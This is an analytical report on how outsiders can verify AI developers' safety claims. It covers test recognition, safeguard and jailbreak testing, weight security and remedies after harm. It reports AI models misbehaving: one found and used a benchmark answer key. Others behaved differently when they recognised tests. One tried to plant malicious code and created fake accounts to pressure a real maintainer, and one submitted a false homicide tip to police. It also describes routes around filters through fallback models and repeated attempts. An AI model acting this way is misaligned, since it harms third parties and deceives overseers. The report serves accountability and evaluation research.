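All these figures assume that the public gets the version and safeguards that the developer tested, and that people make the same mix of requests as the testers did. Attackers will make different requests. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (2026), a proposal to a leading machine-learning conference, covers claims that a concerning capability is absent "under a stated evaluation regime". Launch announcements tend to drop that qualification, but the figures don't cover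 behaviour outside the regime.

### When a model recognises the test

The trials also must not differ from real use in any way that affects the model's behaviour. Suppose a model recognises 900 of the 1,000 trials as tests and always behaves well when it does. Only the other 100 trials then provide evidence about real use, and the upper limit on the failure rate rises from 0.3% to about 3%, or 300,000 failures in ten million uses. If the model recognises all 1,000, the absence of failures sets no limit.

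*The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) collects evidence that models commonly recognise when they are being tested. In March 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had worked out that it was taking a web-research benchmark called BrowseComp, then found the answer key and used it. The company also used a tool for interpreting a model's internals, and found signs of test recognition in about 26% of problems on a coding benchmark and under 1% of real conversations. OpenAI and Apollo Research trained models not to scheme, and covert behaviour fell. But the models also became more aware of their situation, and covert behaviour rose again when the experimenters suppressed reasoning about being in a test. Part of the improvement may therefore have come from the models recognising tests.

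The *evaluation differential* is the rate of some behaviour in test-like situations minus its rate in situations that resemble ordinary use. Evaluators have to report the two rates separately, because an average score can't reveal the difference. A model that always behaves well in tests and never in ordinary use would average 50% on an equal mix of the two situations, and so would a model that behaves well half the time in both.

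How much a differential matters depends on the form of the claim:

| Claim | What remains of it |
|---|---|
| "The model can do this task" | It stands, since one success under test is enough |
| "The model misbehaves 5% of the time" | It holds for tests, and gives a limit for use only if the direction of the difference is known |
| "The model misbehaves less than 10% of the time" | It may be false in use even though the model passed the test |
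| Any claim for which nobody can estimate the difference | It stays weakened until someone can |

Vishwarupe and colleagues illustrate the third row with invented numbers. A model schemes in 5% of tests, and its developer claims a rate of no more than 10% in use. If other evidence suggests that tests suppress scheming by 20 percentage points, the rate in use is 25%, and the claim is false.

The audit procedure TRACE (Test-Recognition Audit for Claim Evaluation) starts from the exact wording of a claim. The auditor builds matched test-like and use-like versions of a task, checks whether blinded judges can tell them apart, and runs the same version of the model on both. The result is a narrower claim, published beside the original. The audit report must also state how the auditor built the two versions, how uncertain the estimate is and which cases the auditor excluded. For a threshold claim,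 the auditor must set the threshold in advance.

TRACE is a sensible way to limit what developers claim, but there is little evidence so far on how well it works. Vishwarupe and colleagues applied it to published accounts of three incidents, none of which included a matched measurement in ordinary use. A model may also detect differences that human judges miss. Some tests, such as bespoke red-team scenarios, have no natural counterpart in ordinary use, so TRACE would leave many claims about catastrophic behaviour undetermined. That result is accurate but doesn't much help someone deciding whether to release a model.

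Developers have begun to publish some of the data TRACE needs. For Mythos 5.2, Anthropic reported that in 43% of the transcripts from its automated behavioural audit, internal readings linked awareness of a test to a choice the model made. The figure was 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. In the LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objected that the card offers little or no estimate of how this awareness changes behaviour, or in which direction. Without that estimate, readers cannot tell how much to correct the audit results.

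### The UK institute's test of Mythos 5

In a July 2026 exercise, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), internet access was on and the cyber safeguards were off. In nine of 43 runs, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations. In the worst case, it tried to insert malicious code into a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) says that no real-world harm resulted.

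Mythos 5 had written in its reasoning that the maintainer was a simulated character. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the episode in a simulation to test how much this mistake mattered. They edited the model's summary of its earlier work to add up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was real and had no part in the exercise. With all 16 added, the model continued the attack in all 25 runs. When they also added an explicit instruction not to attack, it still continued in three of 25 runs.

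Six of the seven models in the main comparison often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, they said an attack would harm real people. The size of this gap between answers and actions depended on the question, and it was clear in just three models when the institute asked only whether the maintainer was real. A developer that tests a model's judgement by asking it questions has therefore not tested its conduct. Stanford HAI's third question is meant to identify this mismatch.

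Järviniemi and colleagues then ran eight models through 100 simulated exercises, repeating each exercise several times for most models, and counted how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to a target outside the exercise. Mythos 5 did so in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, Opus 4.8 in 8%, GPT-5.6 Sol in 7%, Opus 5 in 1% and Mythos 5.1 in 0.3%. Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 never did.

The institute concluded that it could not confidently attribute the fall from Mythos 5 to Opus 5.5 to better alignment, because the newer models might be better at recognising the test. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test in only 2% of its transcripts, while the newer Anthropic models did so much more often.

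The two models with clean results also gave different reasons for holding back. Opus 5.5 mostly reasoned that an attack would be harmful or outside the task. GPT-5.5 mostly cited practical obstacles, so it might attack where attacking is easier. Finding zero failures also doesn't rule out much. Opus 5.5's 300 runs would limit its failure rate to about 1% if they were independent, but they were three repeats of 100 exercises. If a model tends to do the same thing each time it meets an exercise, the limit is closer to 3%. The 8% for Opus 4.8 may be too low, because 153 of its 200 runs reached the limit on how much text it could handle before the exercise ended.

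Astra's result is hard to interpret for a different reason. In 89% of its runs, it correctly stated that its tool results were fabricated. It might behave differently on the real internet, but its attacks went beyond its instructions even in a simulation. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat misbehaviour as important evidence even when a model says that nothing around it is real, because Mythos 5 made the same claim about real people.

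Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment "very low" when it launched Fable 5 in June. In the September card, it raised the rating to "low", citing greater uncertainty after the recent disclosures about how its models behaved in cybersecurity tests.

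## Claims about safeguards

Until mid-2025, the leading developers argued that their models lacked the ability to help anyone make biological weapons. Stein-Perlman (2025), in *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI changed their argument between May and August that year. Each company now said that its most powerful models might help extremists, but not states, make such weapons, and that its safeguards would prevent this.

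At first the companies avoided saying that the models were dangerous. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent in July 2025, it said it would "treat" the product as having High capability in biology and chemistry, though it had no definitive evidence. Treating a model as dangerous is a decision, which no test can show to be false, so the claims that could be tested were now the ones about safeguards.

By late 2026 developers were more direct. In September, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it believed Astra had reached the company's Critical level of cyber capability, and that the safeguards would "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. Anthropic wrote in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) that Fable 5 could give a malicious actor significant help in biology. In November it gave strong safeguards as its reason for offering Fable 5.2 to everyone. Either the safeguards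 or Anthropic's view of them had improved quickly, because less than three months before the Fable 5 launch the company had considered no existing safeguards sufficient for such a model, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026).

Outsiders need to verify different things when a safety claim rests on safeguards instead of a model's inability to do something dangerous. A model that lacks an ability lacks it for every user, including someone who steals the weights, unless someone finds a better way to draw the ability out. Safeguards are part of a running service, so they can fail on any day, and anyone who steals the weights can switch them off. Developers who rely on safeguards also have less reason to measure the danger. Anthropic says that it may spend less time on whether a model has crossed a threshold if the matching protections are already in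 place. That is a sensible use of staff time if the protections work, but it leaves less evidence to rely on when they fail.

### Five assertions in "strong safeguards"

| Assertion | What would support it | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| The safeguard exists | A description, and blocks that a tester can observe | Requests that the developer says it blocks go straight through |
| It covers every route to the model | A list of routes, and logs from each | One product or customer account with no filter |
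| It works at a stated rate against a stated effort | Results on requests the developer hadn't seen, with the testers' hours, skills and access | Testers get past it more often than stated with no more effort |
| It stays in place after updates | Repeated tests and a record of changes | An attack that had stopped working works again |
| It doesn't block too much legitimate use | The share of harmless requests it blocks, by subject | Users measure a much higher share |

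The last assertion belongs on the list because a filter that blocked every request would satisfy the other four. People can also disagree about which safeguards a danger rating requires, as OpenAI and its critics did over GPT-5.3-Codex.

### Filters on harmful requests

Users can confirm that some filters exist, because Anthropic notifies them when it blocks a request to Fable 5 and sends it to a weaker model. But the first version of the Fable 5 system card also described a safeguard that made the model less effective at helping to develop rival frontier models, and Anthropic wrote that it "will not be visible to the user". Someone who got a poor answer couldn't have told whether this safeguard had caused it. Even a visible filter can confuse users. In *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, paddo (2026) recalls that many users thought Fable 5 had become less intelligent when it returned in July.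 An outside benchmarking firm took a day to find that the weights were the same and a classifier was passing the hardest tasks to Opus 4.8.

A filter can cover every dangerous subject without covering every way of reaching the model. For Fable 5.1, Anthropic describes a probe that reads the model's activations on all traffic and a second model that helps decide what to block. On the company's own test set, these filters caught almost every harmful cyber request. But the same weights also run as Mythos 5.1, which has looser safeguards for vetted customers, and in Claude Security, a code-scanning product open to every enterprise customer. Anthropic discloses both uses, but anyone claiming that "the model" has strong safeguards should say whether they are including them. In 2025, Stein-Perlman raised the more basic concern that some companies' filters seemed adequate when switched on, but it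 was unclear whether they were always on.

Attackers can also go through the fallback model. On most interfaces, when a request to Fable 5.1 is flagged, Opus 4.8 answers it instead. According to paddo, every successful break in Anthropic's own attack tests ran on Opus 4.8. Anthropic concludes that Fable 5.1 gives no more help with cyberattacks than Opus 4.8 does. If so, whether the product is safe depends on a separate claim that Opus 4.8 is safe enough.

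The best published evidence on how well the filters work comes from outside testers. Three organisations attacked Fable 5.1's cyber safeguards before its release, and Anthropic reported their results:

| Tester | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Trajectory Labs | About 74 hours and over 6,500 requests | No complete working exploit from Fable 5.1 alone, and no universal jailbreak |
| 10a Labs | Over 6,700 automated and manual prompts | Nothing that an attacker could turn into a weapon |
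| Gray Swan | An automated attacker, on 24 coding scenarios and 200 requests for information | No working exploits, and useful answers to two of the 200 requests |

The word "alone" in the first result matters because Fable 5.1 did help with some working exploits. Trajectory Labs reported 11 candidate breaks, and four of those sessions ended with an exploit that Fable 5.1 had helped with but not produced by itself. These sessions don't refute the claim that Fable 5.1 won't write an exploit, but they might refute a claim that it won't help anyone obtain one. Anthropic expects that weaker models could have produced comparable results unaided. The testers could check this by repeating the tasks without Fable 5.1.

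Bounty programmes bring in more attackers, but readers need to know which version of the safeguards they attacked. In *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*, Anthropic invited researchers to attack classifiers it had not yet deployed. A clean result supports a claim about the released product only if the company releases the same classifiers. In an earlier report on its safeguards, Anthropic separated the results for older classifiers from those for the pre-release version, which makes it easier to check which version each result applies to.

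Government institutes have published less about effort and rates. The UK's AI Security Institute tested Fable 5's safeguards only briefly. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested both the safeguards that Fable 5 launched with and the ones that replaced them in June. Anthropic reported CAISI's favourable verdict, but not how long CAISI had spent or how often its attempts had succeeded. Anthropic also said that the new classifier blocks the bypass reported by Amazon's researchers in over 99% of cases. That figure covers one known technique, so it is weak evidence of how well the classifier would block an unknown one.

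By September Anthropic also had a severity scale, drafted over the summer, and it reported no evidence of a "critical severity" jailbreak for Fable 5.1. This claim is much easier to refute than "strong safeguards", but the threshold for "critical" is high. Anthropic's example of a critical jailbreak scores high on all four of the scale's criteria, including how easy the jailbreak is to obtain, so a universal jailbreak known only to a few experts might not qualify.

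A block rate means little without the number of attempts. OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But attackers can try again. If each attempt independently had an 8.5% chance of success, at least one of 30 would succeed 93% of the time. Real attempts aren't independent, since some requests will fail however often someone tries them, and OpenAI applies stricter rules to accounts that it considers risky. Even so, a claim should give the rate for a stated number of attempts. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a test of this kind, in which the model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of *n* attacks.

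The jailbreak tests in that card target the model without its production filters, so they measure only one layer of protection. Customers use the model with those filters, and the combination probably stops more jailbreaks than the model alone. Measuring how well the whole system works would still require testing the model and filters together.

Figures for legitimate use also depend on which safeguards the developer switched on. In Anthropic's test of harmless requests on sensitive subjects, Fable 5.1 refused none of them through the programming interface. The company ran that test without the additional production safeguards, which it sets to block some requests that are probably harmless. paddo estimates that these safeguards lower scores on Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work, by 5.1 points on tasks that had nothing to do with cyberattacks. OpenAI likewise warns that Astra's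 checks may slow or stop work with no obvious link to cybersecurity.

A developer should report missed harmful requests and blocked harmless ones together. On 7 August 2026, Anthropic announced that it had cut biology-related fallbacks on Fable 5 by about 85%. The company called this an improvement, while *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) called it a loosening. Either could be right, because a drop in fallbacks doesn't show whether the classifier misses more dangerous requests, and switching it off would have cut fallbacks by 100%. If the new classifier is better at telling dangerous requests from harmless ones, it can block fewer harmless requests without missing more dangerous ones, but if Anthropic only moved the threshold, it will miss more. Anthropic says that the classifier did get better and that it would still "generally trigger" on harmful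 and dual-use research content, but doesn't say how often.

### Security of the weights

Developers have better reasons to keep secret how they protect their weights than they do for most other safeguards. A thief could use a plan of the network, a list of staff with access or an account of known weaknesses to work out where to start. Outsiders also need permission to test the protection, which they don't need to test a filter. This makes it hard to check claims about weight security, or to score the promises companies made to the White House about it.

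A developer can still name the attackers it expects to withstand. Security specialists often use a five-level scale from RAND, a US research organisation. Roughly, SL2 should stop ordinary professional criminals, SL3 organised cybercrime groups, and SL5 the most capable states. Stein-Perlman compared what the four developers had claimed by August 2025:

| Developer | Attackers it claimed to withstand | Stein-Perlman's verdict |
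|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Most attackers, including organised cybercrime groups and corporate spies, but excluding some insiders | Adequate if true, but the exclusion is dubious |
| OpenAI | None named; it had "sufficiently minimized" the risks | Probably slightly better than SL2 |
| Google DeepMind | Those that SL2 covers | Credible, but not enough for its models |
| xAI | A motivated attacker who doesn't work for a state | Very implausible |

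DeepMind's claim was the most believable of the four, partly because it was modest. But a true claim can still describe safeguards that are too weak. Stein-Perlman thought SL3 was appropriate for the models of the time, because criminals might steal the weights and publish them.

Anthropic's exclusion covered insiders who had, or could request, access to the systems that process the weights. Stein-Perlman argued that this group probably included many employees, and that an outsider could often break into an employee's account. If so, a company that is vulnerable to many insiders is also vulnerable to many of the outsiders it claims to stop. Anthropic added the exclusion shortly before it had to meet the standard, and Stein-Perlman presumed that it couldn't have met the standard without the exclusion.

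Even if extremists can't steal the weights from the companies, they could still get them if a state stole them and then sold, published or carelessly stored them. The companies' argument therefore needs another component claim, either that states can't steal the weights or that they would keep them safe. Stein-Perlman found that the companies avoided the subject.

Later statements name more specific measures. For Astra, OpenAI lists stricter isolation, encryption of checkpoints (saved copies of the model) and enhanced access controls. These are claims that safeguards exist, and an assessor with access to the company's systems could confirm them. To judge whether the safeguards are strong enough, readers also need to know which attackers they would stop.

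An independent assessor of weight security can confirm that listed controls were working on the dates examined, find out who was able to copy the weights, and report whether a team with a stated budget and starting point managed to take them. The assessor can't show that nobody has ever stolen the weights, since a thief leaves the original in place and may leave no trace. A commercial testing team also can't show that the weights would be safe from an attack by an intelligence service, which has more money and time and may have agents on the developer's staff. An accurate certificate would name the attackers that the assessor imitated and limit its conclusion to them.

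### When a true claim expires

A test result describes the system on the day of the test. Fable's safeguards changed repeatedly in 2026:

- On 11 June, two days after launch, Anthropic revised its system card to record that it had changed how its safeguards on frontier model development behaved.
- By the end of June it had a new cyber classifier, which blocked more harmless coding and debugging requests.
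- In August it narrowed the biology filter. By then, flagged biology requests went to Opus 5, where at launch they had gone to Opus 4.8.
- In September it let Fable 5.1 search source code for vulnerabilities, while still blocking searches of compiled programs.

Each change could make a previously true claim false. For example, "Flagged biology requests go to Opus 4.8" was true in June but false in August. The September change also affects what counts as a failure. The bypass that led to the June export controls got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities, and some of that might now be permitted.

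A new tool can have the same effect even if the filter hasn't changed. On 29 September, OpenAI added an appendix to the Astra card about "dots", always-on agents that run on the model. A block rate measured in short conversations may not apply to an agent that works for days. A developer may also weaken its safeguards on purpose. In 2025, OpenAI's and Anthropic's policies allowed the companies to relax their safeguard requirements if a competitor went ahead without comparable protections. Under DeepMind's policy, its measures might depend on what other companies did.

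A validity period would set a date after which nobody should rely on the result without a new test. For Model M's filter, the developer could write: "This block rate applies to filter version 1.2 until 1 June 2027, or until we change its threshold, the fallback model or the tools that M can use." The period would limit how long a forgotten change could mislead people. A change notice would alert them sooner, giving the date, what changed, which published claims it affects, and whether anyone had repeated the tests. Developers adjust filters too often to announce every adjustment, so they could be required to give notice only when a change makes a published claim false or leaves it untested.

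Parts of this already exist. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* covers its models and actions as of 15 July. The Astra card has a dated change log, although most of its September entries concern evaluations and wording rather than safeguards. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page lists addenda to its system cards, some with dates in their titles. ConductAtlas (2026), an outside automated tracker, saved digital fingerprints of OpenAI's GPT-5 card from 2 and 5 September, and its comparison showed that only links and references had changed. But a document tracker can't detect a new filter threshold if the developer doesn't update the document.

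### What developers can publish safely

Developers can object that publishing details about safeguards helps attackers, and this is true of some details. An attacker who had a filter's exact threshold and training examples could revise a request in private until it was likely to pass. Attackers could also learn when to try again from a notice that a filter has become weaker.

Most of what readers need is less sensitive: that the safeguard exists, what it covers, who assessed it, when, and with what result. Anthropic published nearly all of this about Fable 5.1's cyber filters, including the testers' names and how many requests they sent. A developer could do the same for weight security. An invented example for Model M:

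> From 11 to 29 January 2027, an outside security firm tried to copy Model M's weights, starting from an ordinary employee's account. Six people worked on it full time and did not succeed. The test did not cover physical break-ins or the 25 employees who can copy the weights.

The last sentence could lead a thief to approach those 25 employees. But a capable thief would probably have thought of that already, and without the sentence readers would think the test covered more than it did. If the firm had succeeded, the developer could have delayed publication until it fixed the weakness, up to a limit agreed beforehand.

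These five facts don't let readers repeat the test, so they have to trust the assessor instead of the developer. It therefore matters who chose and paid the assessor, and how much the assessor could see. Anthropic published its August *Risk Report* in redacted form, with sections on the security of its weights and on the scope of the redactions. An assessor who had read the full version could tell the public whether the redacted passages contradict the published claims, without revealing those passages.

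## Claims about remedies after harm

A developer that calls itself responsible implies that it will be accountable for any harm that results when its safeguards fail. Yet developers write far more in their safety documents about preventing harm than about remedying it. The definition of "responsible" development that Brundage and colleagues use also covers only prevention, so a company could meet it without doing anything for the people its systems harm.

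A promise to put things right has at least seven parts:

- *Reporting*: anyone can tell the developer about a problem without risking punishment.
- *Reply*: the developer answers by a deadline.
- *Detection*: the developer looks for harm itself and finds it within a stated time.
- *Notice*: it tells the people affected.
- *Correction*: it fixes the fault or withdraws the product.
- *Compensation*: it pays for the loss.
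- *Means*: it has the money to pay when claims fall due.

None of the twelve parts of the Model M example would get an injured person any money or make the developer look for unreported incidents.

### What outsiders can test by sending reports

Outsiders without special access can test how a company handles reports of harm by sending in reports and timing the replies. One late or missing reply refutes a promise to answer every report within 10 working days. If 60 reports all get replies on time, a tester can be 95% confident that the company misses the deadline for fewer than about 5% of similar reports. The reports should describe real flaws, because invented ones take up staff time that real victims need. Both strangers and well-known researchers should send them, since a company may reply much faster to people it knows.

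The person who reported a fault can partly test whether it was corrected by repeating the request that caused it. If the fault recurs, the developer hasn't fixed it, but if it doesn't, the developer may only have blocked that wording. Only someone with a real loss can test a claim about compensation. People who receive a notice can confirm that it was sent, but people who should have received one may never find out. Checking whether the company detects harm and has the means to remedy it usually requires the company's records.

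Readers can also compare a promise of redress with the developer's terms of service. CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* notes that Anthropic's terms disclaim all warranties in areas such as accuracy, reliability, security and privacy. Such disclaimers are common in software and don't block every lawsuit, but they show what a company has agreed to pay for better than the word "responsible" does.

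### Whether researchers can report flaws safely

Researchers who look for flaws on purpose risk more than ordinary users do, because their methods often break the developer's terms. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) compares the policies of seven companies: OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Inflection, Meta, Midjourney and Cohere. Most prohibited jailbreaking and similar tests, and could close a researcher's account for them. Longpre and colleagues knew of four companies that had suspended accounts during public-interest research. Midjourney repeatedly suspended an artist who had found that its image generator had a "visual plagiarism problem". Longpre and colleagues found evidence of an appeals process only at OpenAI, Inflection and Midjourney.

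Some of the companies promised not to take action against people who reported flaws, but mainly for conventional security problems, such as unauthorised access to accounts. A researcher who got a chatbot to produce hate speech would not have been covered. Meta and Anthropic also kept "final and sole discretion" to decide whether a researcher had acted in good faith.

The chance of getting any response to a report also varied dramatically between companies, and a researcher's connections could affect how well a company received the work. This evidence comes from informal discussions among people who already do such research. It leaves out anyone the terms had deterred, so it may understate the problem.

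Longpre and colleagues propose two commitments. Under a *legal safe harbour*, a company promises not to sue good-faith researchers who follow its disclosure rules, and waives any terms that would forbid their work. Under a *technical safe harbour*, it makes reasonable efforts not to penalise researchers' accounts, hears appeals, and reinstates accounts it has wrongly restricted. In return, researchers report flaws promptly, avoid harming users, and keep sensitive details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. Because this period is limited, a company can't suppress a report by ignoring it.

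One objection is that attackers could pose as researchers. Longpre and colleagues reply that protection would depend on what people did, so anyone who broke the rules would lose it. This works better for lawsuits than for suspensions, because a company has to decide whether to block an account before it knows what the user will do next. They acknowledge this difficulty and suggest that universities or other trusted bodies could vet researchers in advance.

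OpenAI extended its safe harbour to some research on model safety after seeing an early draft of the proposal. A later brief on the work, Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025), still described no major developer as offering comprehensive protection. In January 2026 HackerOne (2026), which runs bug bounties for other companies, launched the *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement*, a standard commitment that any company can adopt. It covers the search for any "potential flaw, vulnerability, or unintended outcome", so it isn't limited to security. A company that adopts it promises not to sue or report good-faith researchers, and to exempt them from terms that would interfere with their work.

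That is close to the legal safe harbour in the 2024 proposal. But the statement contains no promise about suspended accounts or appeals, and it leaves open who decides whether a researcher acted in good faith. At the time of the launch, CyberScoop reported that OpenAI and Anthropic generally kept tighter control of outside research. For example, OpenAI selected its own network of testers, and Anthropic asked researchers to coordinate with it before publishing.

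Company promises matter here because the law protects some researchers better than others. According to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office*, US copyright law has a safe harbour for security research, but probably still forbids bypassing encryption for other kinds of AI research.

### The false tip in Philadelphia

On 18 July 2026, Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5 make up example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. One page, about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia, had a police tip form. The model wrote that it recalled seeing someone "matching the description" in the area, but the site gave no description. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic had told the model never to log in, enter personal data or submit anything destructive,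 but had not ruled out submitting forms.

Anthropic found the tip in its logs on 28 September, 72 days after Claude submitted it, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). It told the police on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI*, and published its own report on 9 October. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police had not known about the tip until Anthropic told them. They found it in the website's records, marked as spam, and confirmed that it had never reached investigators. They called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

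The delay was 81 days, and 72 of them passed before Anthropic found the tip. Anthropic could have kept a promise to notify people within 10 days of discovering an incident, and the police would still have waited 81 days. Part 11 of the Model M example has the same weakness. Its 15-day deadline starts when the developer learns of the harm, as do California's deadlines for reporting serious incidents. Anthropic published 11 days after it found the tip. Such a deadline would never start for a developer that never read its logs, so a promise to notify people also needs a promise to detect incidents.

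Unusually, outsiders could confirm the dates in this case, because the police had their own records and spoke publicly. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes several other cases, some involving US government websites, and reports that the company notified each agency. Anthropic withheld the organisations' names at their request and to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. Those are good reasons, but without the names, outsiders cannot confirm that a notice arrived unless the recipient comes forward.

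Anthropic also judged that the cases had "minimal real-world impact". In Philadelphia that was partly luck, since the tip landed in spam. In response, the company turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring would "reliably catch behaviors like these". That condition would be easier to check if Anthropic had said what share of such behaviour the monitoring must catch, and how soon.

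Claims about detection are hard to check, even for people with political power. In a follow-up letter to Anthropic about earlier incidents, the office of US Rep. Casar asked again whether anyone at the company or at the security firm Irregular had noticed unusual activity before 23 July, and who was responsible for reviewing the network logs. According to the letter, Anthropic's first response did not address the question.

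An auditor could test detection with planted incidents, much as writers can test training data with canaries. The auditor would set up websites with forms that a model should not submit, and the developer would include these sites in its tests without telling the staff who review the logs. The auditor could then measure how long those staff took to report a submission.

### Character.AI's bankruptcy

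A promise of compensation is worth little if the company can't pay. Character.AI let people talk to chatbots that played characters. Early in 2026 it settled several lawsuits that accused it of pushing teenagers to self-harm and suicide, according to Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*. On 12 October it filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy, which under US law lets a company keep operating while it reorganises or sells its assets.

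Character.AI's chief executive blamed its bankruptcy on "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds", as quoted in CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*. In a court filing reproduced in part in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026), the company listed possible liabilities from litigation and high costs among the causes. Harm to users can therefore help use up the money that would have compensated them, and a company is most likely to run short when many people have claims against it.

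Character.AI said in its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026) that it wanted to sell its assets "free and clear of all liens, claims, interests, and encumbrances". A buyer on those terms gets the service without the old company's debts. People with claims against the old company generally have to seek payment from the sale proceeds, alongside its other creditors and after any whose debts are secured by its assets.

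Smirks and Pangs Acquisition won the auction for the service with a bid of over $32 million, as Character.AI announced in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). The bid includes $24.7 million in cash, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). Disney is to pay another $20 million, mainly for a licence to some of the company's intellectual property. The two deals would bring in about $45 million in cash for all creditors, before the costs of the case. The court still has to approve them and has scheduled a hearing for 7 and 8 December.

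The identity of the buyer matters for promises that don't involve money. Smirks and Pangs was formed on 13 November, a day before Character.AI named it as the opening bidder, so users had no record to judge it by. Character.AI tried to keep the bidder's backer secret until the judge required disclosure, and then named Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm. Forty-two state attorneys general moved to block the sale. By their count, the data includes chats from more than 21 million American accounts, 2.1 million of which belong to minors.

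Earlier in November, 39 states and the District of Columbia had set nine conditions for handling Character.ai's user data. The draft sale contract included none of them, according to *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions* (Rijo, 2026). Under the deal the buyer signed on 16 November, promises about users' privacy would end when the sale closed, according to *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent* (Rijo, 2026).

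Character.AI has since announced that it will not transfer the accounts or data of users under 18 to the buyer. An auditor could check this by comparing the transferred accounts with the company's records of users' ages, though those records may be wrong for children who lied about their age. The company also describes the buyer as committed to "high safety and privacy standards". Nobody could check that without knowing what the standards are, and a company that has sold its business would find it hard to enforce them.

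### A remedy commitment for Model M

The commitment below is also invented. It would replace the reply and disclosure deadlines in parts 10 and 11 but leave the withdrawal trigger in part 12 unchanged.

| Part | What the developer promises | What would show that it broke the promise |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting | Anyone can report any harmful behaviour on a public form. The developer won't sue or suspend good-faith researchers, and an outside panel settles disputes about good faith | A lawsuit or suspension that the panel finds unjustified, and that the developer doesn't reverse within 5 working days |
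| Reply | Every report gets a decision and a reason within 10 working days | One dated report with no decision after 10 working days |
| Detection | Staff review the logs of every internal test on live websites within 7 days | A log with no review by the eighth day, or a planted incident that the review missed |
| Notice | If M acts on someone's system without permission, the developer tells them within 3 days of finding out and within 10 days of the event | The owner's record of the event, set beside the date of the notice |
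| Correction | Within 30 days of confirming a fault, the developer fixes it or switches off the feature involved | On day 31 the feature is still on, and the reported request still causes the harm |
| Compensation | An independent arbitrator decides claims for injury or financial loss within 90 days, and the developer pays any award within 30 more | An award that remains unpaid after 30 days |
| Means | A trust for claimants holds at least $50 million, and its trustee publishes the balance every month | A balance below $50 million, or a month without a statement |

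If Anthropic had made this commitment, it would have had to review the Philadelphia run by 25 July and tell the police by 28 July. The police could have shown that the notice was 71 days late from the date on the tip and the date Anthropic contacted them, without knowing when the company found the tip.

The 10-day limit applies only to actions on other people's systems because those usually leave a dated record. Other harms, such as the effect of months of conversations on a lonely teenager, may have no clear date, so a developer could miss a fixed deadline without being careless. For such harms, the reply and compensation deadlines matter more.

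The trust is meant to protect claimants if the developer goes bankrupt. The developer could also promise that any buyer of Model M would take over these commitments, but a bankruptcy court might approve a sale free of them. Money already in a properly drafted trust for claimants is generally out of other creditors' reach. Even so, $50 million would cover only 50 awards of $1 million each, which may be too little for a product with millions of users.

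## What the parts prove when put back together

Suppose an auditor has examined the twelve parts of the claim "Model M is safe to release" and is 95% confident in each one. The developer's argument holds only if all twelve are true. The chance of that could be anywhere from 40% to 95%, depending on how the parts are related.

### The chance that every part holds

If the parts are independent, so that learning whether one is true gives no information about the others, the chance that all of them hold is the product of the separate chances:

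0.95¹² ≈ 0.54

An auditor who knows nothing about how the parts are related can still work out limits. Call the chance that a part is false the *doubt* about it, here 5%. The chance that at least one part is false can't exceed the sum of the twelve doubts, because that sum counts any case in which several parts fail together more than once. So, writing *d*₁ to *d*₁₂ for the doubts:

P(all parts true) ≥ 1 − (*d*₁ + *d*₂ + … + *d*₁₂) = 1 − 12 × 0.05 = 0.40

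The upper limit is 95%, since the whole list can't be more likely to be true than any one part of it.

Suppose each of the twelve parts is false in five of 100 equally likely cases. If all twelve are false in the same five cases, they all hold in the other 95. If no two are ever false in the same case, one part is false in each of 60 cases, and all twelve hold in only 40.

For an auditor to be at least 95% confident in the whole list, their doubts about the twelve parts must add up to no more than 5%. Split evenly, that is about 0.42% per part, so the auditor has to be about 99.6% confident in each one. Assuming the parts are independent barely lowers this requirement, because the twelfth root of 0.95 is also about 99.6%.

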